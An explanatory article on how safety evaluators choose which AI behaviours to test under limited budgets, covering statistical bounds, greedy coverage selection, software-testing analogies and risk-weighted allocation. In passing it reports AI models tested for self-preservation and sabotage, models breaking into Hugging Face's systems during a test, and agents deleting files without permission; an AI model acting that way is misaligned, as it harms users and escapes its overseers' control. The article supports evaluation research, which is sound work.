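# Choosing which behaviours to test when safety evaluation budgets are limited

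## What a limited testing budget can and cannot show

A safety evaluation is one or more tests of whether an AI system does something harmful, such as deceiving a user, helping with an attack or deleting data without permission. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these evaluations before a model is released, and the results are used to help decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. A general-purpose system could go wrong in many ways, each in countless situations, so an evaluator can run only a small share of the tests that might reveal a problem. Someone has to decide which behaviours to test and how much to test each one. A behaviour here is a kind of thing the system might do, such as deceiving a user, that counts as one item to test. A failure is one observed instance of an unwanted behaviour.

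### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation, at its simplest, as giving an AI system an input and then applying some logic to grade the output. A test of behaviour usually has three parts. The first is the scenario, which the evaluator sets up with instructions, a simulated user and perhaps an email account or a set of files. The second is the run, in which the model acts in that scenario, for a single reply or for hundreds of steps. The third is the judgement, in which a person, a program or another AI model reviews the record and decides whether the unwanted behaviour occurred. Evaluators call one run of one scenario a trial, and they repeat trials because the same model can behave differently on the next attempt.

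Testing even a few behaviours can take thousands of runs. Bloom, an open-source tool for automated testing, starts from a written description of a behaviour. One AI model invents scenarios, another plays the user and supplies the results of any tools, and a third scores each record from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage during long tasks. They ran three sets of 100 trials for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in total. The judging is also imperfect. On 40 records that the team labelled by hand, the best AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones (1 would mean the same ordering throughout), and the second-best judge's scores had a correlation of 0.75.

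### The parts of a budget

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on shared benchmarks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. That averages a little under $2 a run, but costs varied widely, and putting one leading model through a single benchmark could cost $2,829. Running everything eight times to see how consistent the agents are would cost roughly $320,000. The leaderboard measures agents' capabilities rather than their safety, but a safety test in which an agent works through a long task uses computing in the same way.

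The cost of expert time is harder to estimate. People have to design scenarios, check that they are realistic and read the test records. Anthropic rates human graders as the best for quality, but also as slow and expensive.

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access and time. Many get only "black-box" access, which lets them send queries and read the outputs but not examine the model's internal workings. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testing periods before release ran from less than a week to more than 20 business days. A list by miclchen, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled and a person only spot-checked, reports that the independent evaluator METR worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025, while the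 UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a testing period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks.

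By July 2026 the constraints had tightened. Testers quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had a single connection to the model, which they shared with other testing groups, and soon hit its usage cap. Benchmarks were becoming too expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a harder cybersecurity benchmark would mean buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Companies gave access voluntarily, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said evaluators had to "stay on their good side". The article came out a week after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

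Access has since improved for some evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes late testing of the finished model as common "until recently", and argues for evaluators who work inside the company with the access of an employee. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR that kind of access to its internal systems in October 2026. In the same month, the US government dropped its request that American developers keep unreleased models from the British institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Evaluators with better access still have to choose what to test, because their runs and hours are limited.

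### Failure probability, severity and exposure

Some behaviours matter far more than others, and three quantities help to compare them. Failure probability is the chance that a single test, or a single use, produces the failure. Severity is how much harm one failure does if it happens in real use. Exposure is how often real use creates the conditions in which the failure can occur: an assistant that has no access to a user's files cannot delete them. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm:

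expected harm = exposure × failure probability × severity

In an invented example, an assistant handles a million sessions a day. In 100,000 of them, a user asks for advice that the assistant might give too confidently. It does so 2% of the time, and each instance costs the user $5 on average, which makes 2,000 failures and $10,000 of harm a day. In another 1,000 sessions, the assistant has the chance to delete important files without permission. It does so in one of them a day on average, at a cost of $50,000. The deletions cause five times as much harm as the overconfident advice, even though the overconfident advice is 2,000 times as frequent.

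Ranking behaviours by expected harm requires estimates of exposure, failure rate and severity. Testing mostly informs the failure rate. Evaluators have to estimate exposure from data or guesses about how people use the system, and severity by judging the consequences of a failure, so more testing will not supply either estimate.

### What a clean result shows

If an evaluator runs *n* independent tests for one behaviour and sees no failures, the failure probability may be zero, or it may be small and the tests missed it by chance. The rule of three, a standard statistical result, gives a 95% upper bound on that probability of about 3/*n*.

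The derivation is short. If the failure probability is *p*, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the less believable a clean run becomes. Statisticians customarily draw the line at the value of *p* for which a clean run would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

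A thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure probability as high as 0.3%. Over a billion uses, that would allow up to 3 million failures if every use created the conditions for one, or up to 3,000 if only one use in 1,000 did. The true number may be zero, but the thousand tests cannot distinguish zero from these upper limits. A billion uses is realistic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations of thousands of examples with deployed models that might process billions of queries every day, so it proposes a way to forecast failures beyond the test sample.

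The upper bound on the failure rate falls only in proportion to the number of tests. Lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million tests with no failures, which would cost around $5.5 million for a single behaviour at the leaderboard's average price. Tests with one question and one answer are far cheaper, but it takes just as many of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to papers from 1934 and 1983.

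The same arithmetic gives the chance that an unsafe model passes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this chance for test sets of several sizes, including AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests, and the study's largest suite, which has 2,100 questions.

| True failure probability | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | In 2,100 tests | In 10,000 tests |
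|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 100 attempts will almost certainly fail at least once on AdvBench, but one that fails once in 10,000 will nearly always show no failures. Kaur therefore argues that evaluators should keep using benchmarks for common failures, where a clean result is strong evidence, but stop presenting clean results as evidence that rare and catastrophic failures are absent.

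All these figures assume that the tests are independent, but real tests often aren't. Benchmark authors tend to write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A thousand tests then carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the ceiling rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adapting each to the result of the last, has run only one trial.

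The tests also have to resemble real use. When Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came only from ordinary users, and the benchmark prompts may be much closer to what deliberate attackers send. Still, a ceiling calculated on one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

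### Discovery, estimation and assurance

The value of a clean result also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the aim is to discover which failures exist, one confirmed instance of a failure is enough, and the next test is better used to look for something else. Petri, an automated tool that preceded Bloom, serves this purpose. To follow up on suspicious behaviour, it can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, or write the beginning of the model's reply.

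Estimation means measuring how often a known failure occurs, which takes many trials. If the evaluator steers those trials towards failure, the rate describes only the test. Bloom therefore leaves out Petri's steering features. Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri first to find a behaviour, then Bloom to measure how widespread it is.

A release decision requires assurance, which is evidence that serious failures are absent or acceptably rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that no finite set of tests can fully provide this for a general-purpose system, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited. Navaie proposes that the evidence should be more stringent the more severe and harder to reverse the possible failure is. Kaur quantifies a similar idea with a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary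 delay, and who initially thinks a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. The regulator would need 915 tests with no failures before approving the model. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the regulator would need 9,204, and each further tenfold drop in the rates would increase the number about tenfold.

The best way to spend a testing budget can depend on which of the three aims it serves. A thousand clean tests of one behaviour are nearly useless to someone looking for new failures, but may be exactly what the regulator needs.

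### Breadth and depth

With a fixed budget, an evaluator has to trade breadth (testing more behaviours) against depth (running more tests of each). An evaluator with 9,000 tests could cover 18 behaviours with 500 tests each, and no failures in 500 tests would put a behaviour's failure probability below 0.6%. Spreading the same budget over 900 behaviours would cover 50 times as many kinds of harm, but with only ten tests each, a behaviour that never failed could still have a failure probability as high as about 26% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers).

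Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows that running each prompt only a few times can miss failures. The study tested four models on about 90 risky prompts from 18 categories, first with three trials per prompt, as benchmarks commonly do, and then with 100. With three trials, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1, and some categories showed no failures. With 100 trials, failures appeared in many more categories, and every model had fewer prompts with no failures. Probability explains much of this, because a prompt that produces a failure 5% of the time will pass three trials 86% of the time, but will pass 100 trials less than 1% of the time.

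The extra depth also made it possible to estimate the number of failures in use by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability. For every 100,000 requests like those in the test, Google's small Gemma 3N model would give about 5,400 harmful answers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B about 1,300. Counting every failure to refuse as well raises Gemma's figure to about 19,500 but GPT-OSS's only to about 1,700, so the comparison depends heavily on what the judge counts as a failure. The trials provide no evidence about behaviours outside the 18 categories.

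There are three main views on how an evaluator should divide the budget. Those who favour coverage would test as many kinds of behaviour as possible, because failures in untested behaviours can go unnoticed. Risk-weighted allocation gives more tests to behaviours with higher expected harm, even if others get few or none. Supporters of adaptive allocation would plan little in advance and choose each test based on the results so far.

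## The case for covering as many behaviours as possible

Evaluators usually don't know in advance where a model will fail, and they get no evidence about behaviours that nobody tests. Supporters of coverage therefore argue for testing as many behaviours as possible.

The first ten clean tests of a behaviour lower the upper bound on its failure probability from 100% to about 26%, but the next ten lower it only to 14%. An evaluator therefore learns more from the first few tests of a behaviour than from adding the same number to one that has already passed many, which favours covering more behaviours.

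Testing more behaviours also helps evaluators find failures. Suppose a model is unsafe on five of 100 behaviours, failing 30% of the tests for each of the five, and the evaluator doesn't know which five they are. With 1,000 tests, running ten on every behaviour would reveal 4.9 of the five on average, since the model would pass all ten tests for an unsafe behaviour only about 3% of the time. Running 100 tests on each of ten randomly chosen behaviours would reveal 0.5 on average, because 90% of the behaviours would go untested. The advantage of breadth nearly disappears if the model fails only one in 1,000 tests for each unsafe behaviour. Both plans would then reveal about 0.05 unsafe behaviours on average, with the broad plan very slightly ahead.

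In this set-up, spreading tests across more behaviours never does worse than concentrating them on fewer. Each further test of the same behaviour adds less to the chance of seeing at least one failure, so moving a test from a heavily tested behaviour to a lightly tested one always raises the expected number of discoveries. This assumes that the evaluator has no information about which behaviours are worse, that all of them matter equally, and that starting on a new behaviour uses no more of the budget than another test of an old one. The last assumption is often false, because someone has to design the new scenario.

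### Where the lists come from

Covering many behaviours requires a list of them, and one way to make one is to collect what governments and companies already prohibit. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on a list drawn from 8 government regulations in the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The list's four broad headings, such as societal risks, divide into 16 categories, then 45, and finally 314 specific risks. The team used AI models to draft risky requests for each specific risk and had people edit them, which produced 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per risk.

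The list exposed gaps in earlier benchmarks. Of the 45 mid-level categories, HarmBench covered 12 (26%), HEx-PHI covered 23 (51%) and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older test sets, covered 32 (71%). All three omitted automated decision-making, such as a model deciding whether a person gets a loan. When Zeng and colleagues gave models an applicant's finances and asked for a decision, most models gave one without any caution about using it in practice.

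The finest tier also showed differences that a coarser list would hide. Models refused hate speech more consistently than anything else. They mostly refused to write it about people's age, but many were much more willing to write it about people's occupation, gender or genetic information. If a benchmark had a single entry for hate speech, a model could pass or fail depending on which group the benchmark's author picked.

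A fixed list goes out of date as new laws appear. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) automates the updates. Software searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules, and an AI model extracts clauses that describe a testable harm. Another AI agent then works down the four tiers and either matches each clause to an existing risk or proposes a new one for a person to review. The first update brought the total to 335 by adding 21 risks, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), autonomous cyberattacks and violations of children's privacy. The software can add risks only at the lowest tier, so people still have to make any larger change to the structure. It also doesn't search company policies.

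Naphade tested 14 models on the new list, scoring each response from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but only because filters in front of the models blocked every prompt, so their scores are evidence about the filters and don't show how the models would behave without them. The other 12 models averaged between 0.17 and 0.89. Automated decision-making, which the three older benchmarks had left out, was among the weakest categories, and nine of the 12 scored below 0.1 on it. This is good evidence that testing a broad list of behaviours reveals weaknesses, though it doesn't establish how much harm this weakness causes.

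Covering so many risks left few tests for each. Each model faced two prompts per risk in four languages, which makes eight runs per risk. Even if all eight were independent, a clean result would still be consistent with a failure probability of up to 31%, and translations of the same prompt are hardly independent.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also criticises the original AIR list for not specifying which risks might emerge outside the institutions that wrote the rules. Any list built from rules has this problem, because it contains only what somebody has thought to regulate. The paper's other criticism is that the benchmark uses single exchanges, so it cannot show how problems develop as a model interacts with users and its surroundings.

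*PASTABench* (2026) adapts hazard frameworks from safety engineering to the sequences of actions that AI agents take. It divides harms by their consequences into five categories and 13 subcategories, and contains 1,139 samples. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) starts instead from the four systemic risks that the EU code of practice prioritises, including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks. It links existing benchmarks to particular harms, and those harms to the four risks. It then assembles 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks, limiting how many come from each and removing near-duplicates.

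Without a list, a large set of questions can look broad but miss whole categories of behaviour. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used AI models to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research on its own. This is partly because nearly 60% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and another 30% from a test of social bias. We can therefore conclude little from the study about specialised safety tests, some of which do look for such behaviour.

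The available evidence suggests that a model's performance on one safety behaviour may not predict its performance on others, which weakens the case for testing only a few. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, and agents that break rules to reach a goal. If safety were a single general trait, the four benchmarks would rank the models in roughly the same order. Kendall's *W*, which measures such agreement from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10, no better than chance. With only 12 models, the test could have missed a modest agreement, and differences in the benchmarks' methods might explain some of the disagreement. Still, the result does not support testing one kind of risk and assuming that a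 model will perform similarly on the others.

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks for agents against ten risk categories. They found broad coverage overall, but concluded that counting the categories a benchmark covers often overstates how deeply it tests them.

### Choosing tests that overlap

One scenario can often reveal several behaviours. An agent managing someone's email might leak private information, exceed its permissions and hide a mistake in a single run. Scenarios also overlap in the behaviours they reveal, so the evaluator has to choose scenarios that reveal many behaviours between them. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose a given number *k* of sets from a collection so that their union is as large as possible. Here each set contains the behaviours that one scenario can reveal.

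Checking every combination of tests soon becomes impossible, since there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 tests from 200. No known method is guaranteed to find the best choice quickly in every case. Greedy selection is a simple alternative in which the evaluator, at each step, picks the test that adds the most behaviours not yet covered (the largest marginal gain).

In this invented example, the evaluator can afford three of five scenarios and wants to cover 12 behaviours, numbered 1 to 12.

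| Scenario | Behaviours it can reveal | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 | 5 (chosen) | – | – |
| File clean-up | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 (chosen) |
| Customer service | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Coding task | 9, 10, 11, 12 | 4 | 3 (chosen) | – |
| Web research | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The evaluator picks the email assistant first because it covers the most behaviours. The email assistant already covers behaviour 9, so the coding task adds only three new ones, but that is still more than any other remaining scenario adds. In the last round, file clean-up and customer service tie, and the evaluator picks file clean-up. Web research covered as many behaviours as most of the other scenarios at the start, but it would now add none. The three chosen scenarios cover ten behaviours and miss 7 and 8.

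The best possible choice is file clean-up, customer service and the coding task, which together cover all 12 behaviours. Greedy selection missed this combination because it first picks the best single scenario, the email assistant, which overlaps with all three.

How badly can greedy selection do? The answer depends on a property called submodularity, the formal version of diminishing returns. Write *f*(*A*) for the value of a set of tests *A*, here the number of behaviours it covers. The function *f* is submodular if, whenever *A* is contained in a larger set *B* and *t* is a test outside *B*,

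*f*(*A* ∪ {*t*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*t*}) − *f*(*B*)

In words, a test adds at least as much to the smaller set as to the larger one. Coverage satisfies this because if *t* adds a behaviour to *B*, no test in *B* already covers that behaviour, so no test in *A* does either. Coverage is also monotone, meaning that adding a test never lowers it.

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, for any function with both properties that starts at zero, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best value possible with *k* tests. The proof follows the gap between the greedy score so far and the best possible score, which we can call OPT:

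1. Adding all *k* tests from the best set to those already chosen would bring the score to at least OPT, because *f* is monotone. Together, then, they would close the whole gap.
2. Because *f* is submodular, the gains from adding each of those *k* tests separately sum to at least the gain from adding them all together. At least one of them must therefore close 1/*k* of the gap on its own.
3. Greedy selection picks the test with the largest gain, so it also closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. What remains is at most (1 − 1/*k*) times the previous gap.
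4. The gap starts at OPT, so after *k* steps it is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × OPT. That factor is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%, which leaves at least 63% covered.

In the example, *k* is 3 and the gap starts at 12. The proof guarantees a gap of at most 8 after one step, 5.3 after two and 3.6 after three. The actual gaps were 7, 4 and 2. Other fast methods may do better on a particular problem, but none can guarantee a better fraction for every coverage problem unless P = NP, which would mean that many apparently hard problems have fast solutions.

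Greedy selection is guaranteed to cover at least about 63% as many behaviours as the best set of the same number of available tests. If the best 20 tests in a collection cover only 60 of 300 behaviours, greedy selection is guaranteed to cover only about 38. The guarantee also depends on conditions that real evaluations may not meet.

The 63% guarantee for simple greedy selection requires all tests to cost the same. Suppose the evaluator has $3,000. One long agent scenario costs the whole budget and covers five behaviours, while 100 short scenarios cost $30 each and each cover four behaviours that no other scenario covers. Simple greedy selection would choose the long scenario and cover five behaviours instead of 400. Choosing by gain per dollar solves this case but can fail in others, when a cheap early purchase leaves too little money for a broad, expensive test. More elaborate methods,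 which also try every affordable starting set of three tests, restore the guarantee.

The evaluator must also know each test's gain in advance. For coverage, this means knowing which behaviours a scenario gives the model a chance to show, which an evaluator can often judge from the design. Knowing which failures the scenario will produce is much harder, and one run in which the model could have lied but didn't is weak evidence that it won't. Finally, the objective must be submodular, and it may not be if, for example, two tests together reveal something that neither reveals alone.

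The evaluator can weight each behaviour, for example by its severity, and maximise the total weight covered, with the same guarantee. Someone who favours breadth can therefore still prioritise the most serious behaviours.

### Redundancy among existing benchmarks

Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, applied greedy selection to the scores of 295 models on 12 real benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on another, running both adds little information.

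To measure the overlap, Wang calculated an effective number of dimensions from the correlations between benchmarks. The eigenvalues λ of the correlation matrix indicate how much of the variation in scores lies along each independent direction. For 12 benchmarks they sum to 12, and the effective number of dimensions is

*d* = 12² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₁₂²)

*d* would be 12 if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, since every eigenvalue would be 1, and it would be 1 if they were perfectly correlated, since one eigenvalue would be 12 and the rest zero. For all 295 models, *d* was only 2.11, because strong models tend to beat weak ones at everything. Among the top half, where that general difference matters less, it was 4.80, so the 12 benchmarks gave a little under five benchmarks' worth of independent information about the leading models.

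Wang then defined coverage as the share of the variation between models that a set of benchmarks accounts for, and argued that this measure is submodular. Seven benchmarks chosen greedily reached 90% coverage among the top half. Four of them were selected more than 90% of the time when the analysis was repeated on resampled data. Benchmarks selected using models from one period kept at least 93% of their coverage on models from another.

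Greedy selection helped most when the budget was very small. With two benchmarks, the greedy choice preserved the full ranking of models much better than a random pair (rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.53). With seven, greedy selection no longer helped preserve the ranking (0.88 against 0.89 for random choices). Safety evaluators usually have the budget for only a small part of what they might test, which is when selection seems to help most.

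However, these benchmarks tested capability, and the study measured coverage by variation between models rather than by the range of hazards tested. If every model were equally willing to help with an attack, a test for it would show no differences between them and add nothing to this kind of coverage, although it might be the most important test available. Wang also expects safety benchmarks to fit the study's mathematical model less well. The study gives evaluators a way to find redundant tests, but its figure of seven benchmarks does not apply to safety.

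### Whether coverage finds more faults

Covering a category is useful only if it helps find the faults inside it. Software engineers have studied a very similar problem for decades. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries at least one input from each. Random testing skips this step and draws inputs at random.

Early comparisons of random and partition testing surprised people who expected partition testing to win easily. According to Böhme and Paul's *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014), Duran and Ntafos found in 1984 that the two methods revealed very similar numbers of errors. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with different settings in 1990 and found partition testing only slightly ahead. Weyuker and Jeng then showed that the success of partition testing depends on how failures are distributed among the classes of inputs.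 It works best when the inputs in each class either all fail or all pass, because one test then shows whether the whole class fails.

Behaviour categories are rarely uniform. The hate speech results varied with the target, and in Broadwater's repeated trials, some prompts failed only part of the time. One or two tests may therefore provide little information about a category.

Böhme and Paul modelled testing in which every class is uniform but finding the classes takes time. The systematic tester takes *c* units of time per test and always hits an untested class, while the random tester takes one unit per test but often hits the same classes again. They measure progress by the share of all possible inputs that lie in classes already tested. They call this share the degree of confidence, *x*, which is unrelated to the 95% confidence level used for upper bounds on failure probability.

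Suppose there are 100 classes of equal size and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 80 units of time, the systematic tester has run 40 tests and covered 40% of the inputs, while the random tester has run 80 and covered about 55%. Both reach 80% after about 160 units, and from then on the systematic tester is ahead. Random testing slows down because more of its tests land in classes it has already covered.

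For classes of any size, they derived a limit on how expensive systematic tests can be. To reach *x* first on average, the systematic tester needs

*c* < 1 / (*e* · *x* · (1 − *x*))

At 90%, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41 milliseconds. At 99%, the limit rises to about 37 because random testing is slow to reach the last few classes.

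These limits overstate how much more systematic tests can cost before systematic testing loses its advantage. With classes of equal size, it loses at 90% once its tests cost more than about 2.6 times as much. In the simulations that Böhme and Paul (2015) added in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, the actual break-even cost ratio at 99% was never above 7. Real testers also don't know the true classes, so some of their tests would be wasted. In AI evaluation, an hour of an expert's time designing a scenario for an untested behaviour could easily cost far more than four times as much as replaying a query from a log of real conversations.

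Defenders of coverage reasonably reply that this measure rewards covering common inputs. Dangerous failures may occupy a tiny part of the input space, and an evaluator who has covered 99% of ordinary use could have missed all of them. The number of distinct failures the tests reveal matters more for safety.

Judged by how many errors it finds in a given time, systematic testing can be worthwhile even when each test takes much longer. In one simulation, Böhme and Paul divided the inputs into 1,000 classes. A few classes were huge, but most covered less than a millionth of the inputs. They placed 20 errors, mainly in the small classes. On average, 10,000 random tests found fewer than three of them. A systematic tester could spend about 100 times as long on each test and still find as many errors in the same total time.

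The mathematics explains why. With time for *n* random tests, *k* classes, and a smallest failing class that makes up a fraction *q* of the inputs, the limit on the cost of a systematic test becomes

*c* ≤ (*n* / *k*) / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

When *q* is so small that even *n* random tests would probably miss the class, the denominator is roughly *nq*, and the limit becomes about 1/(*kq*). If there are a million classes and the smallest failing one contains one in every 100 million inputs, a systematic test could cost up to about 100 times as much as a random one before random testing was certain to be the better choice. This is only an upper limit, so the break-even point can be lower. Still, the rarer the failing inputs are, the more an evaluator can justify spending on a test that targets them.

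This reply works only if the list contains the rare class and a test can reach it. The model also assumes that an input that fails once will always fail, which would make one test per class enough. An AI model that deletes files in one run out of 1,000 would usually pass that single test. To catch such behaviour, the evaluator needs a scenario aimed at it and many repeated runs.

Böhme and Paul also showed how to combine the two methods. The tester starts with quick random tests and switches to systematic ones when finding the next new class at random is expected to take longer than running one systematic test. If the classes are equal in size and a systematic test takes *c* times as long as a random one, the tester switches after covering a share of 1 − 1/*c* of the classes. That share is half if systematic tests take twice as long, and 80% if they take five times as long. In the simulations,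 this combination did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both. An AI evaluator could do something similar by sampling ordinary use until new kinds of failure become rare, then switching to scenarios aimed at the listed behaviours that the samples never reached.

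## The case for testing where expected harm is greatest

The harm that behaviours cause can differ by many orders of magnitude, but the argument for breadth treats them all as equally important. The overconfident advice in the earlier example cost a user $5 on average. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous capabilities, covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even $100 billion is 20 billion times as much as $5. An evaluator who gives both risks the same number of tests is implicitly judging that the worse one is rare enough to offset the difference in harm. Supporters of risk weighting would rather make that judgement openly.

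Moving a few tests from each less harmful behaviour to the most harmful one can make a severe failure much easier to catch. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 tests for 100 behaviours, and the model has a 1% chance of failing each test. One behaviour would do 1,000 times as much harm as any other. With ten tests per behaviour, the evaluator has a 10% chance of seeing the most harmful one. Taking two tests from each of the other 99 behaviours gives the most harmful one 208 tests and raises that chance to 88%. The expected number of unsafe behaviours found falls only from 9.6 to 8.5.

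The evaluator in this example knows which behaviour is the severe one. Most disagreement about risk weighting is over how often evaluators know this.

### Operational profiles and risk-based testing

Software engineers began weighting their tests long before anyone evaluated chatbots. In the early 1990s John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, popularised the operational profile, a list of the things people do with a program and the probability of each. Testers draw their tests in the same proportions, so they tend to find the faults that users would meet most often. The share of tests that fail is also an estimate of the share of uses that will fail.

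Testing operations in proportion to how often they are used accounts for exposure but not for severity. If one call in 1,000 through a telephone exchange is an emergency call, only one test in 1,000 would check that emergency calls work. Testers can correct for this by giving extra tests to rare operations whose failure would be serious. In risk-based testing, which spread in the late 1990s, testers score each feature for how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure would do, multiply the two scores, and test the highest-scoring features first.

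*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, cited earlier for its criticism of the AIR list, applies operational profiles to AI. In an example using Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, it multiplies the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Harmful requests not refused | Such requests per million queries | Not refused, per million queries |
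|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

(The paper prints figures equivalent to 11,500 and 1,200 for the last two rows, which do not follow from its own formula.)

Haiku was about seven times as likely to comply with a request for sexual content as with one about self-harm, and requests for sexual content were 119 times as common. The expected number of failures was therefore about 820 times as high for sexual content. But if one failure over self-harm does more than 820 times as much harm as one over sexual content, self-harm is the larger risk despite its 11 failures per million.

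Models that fail equally often can also differ in expected harm if one is used more. In the same paper's trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because the calculation assigned 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. The exposure figures are rough estimates, and nobody observed the harm itself.

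Few benchmarks provide the information an evaluator would need to estimate expected harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those justify the levels on a principled basis, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from an AI model, or give no reason. The review also found that 170 benchmarks (81%) test only predefined, known risks. The team sorted the benchmarks by hand and says the counts indicate trends and are not exact.

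### How companies and the EU select risks

Leading developers already concentrate their most thorough testing on a few severe risks. OpenAI gives a capability this treatment, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- "Plausible": someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- "Measurable": evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm.
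- "Severe": the harm could reach the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- "Net new": nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, without advanced AI.
- "Instantaneous or irremediable": people would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could prevent or repair it.

Three categories qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI measures them for every release the framework covers. It also uses severity to set priorities within a category, putting biological tests ahead of chemical ones "given the higher potential severity of biological threats".

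This version of the framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but was still applying it in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave a model the top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", for the first time.

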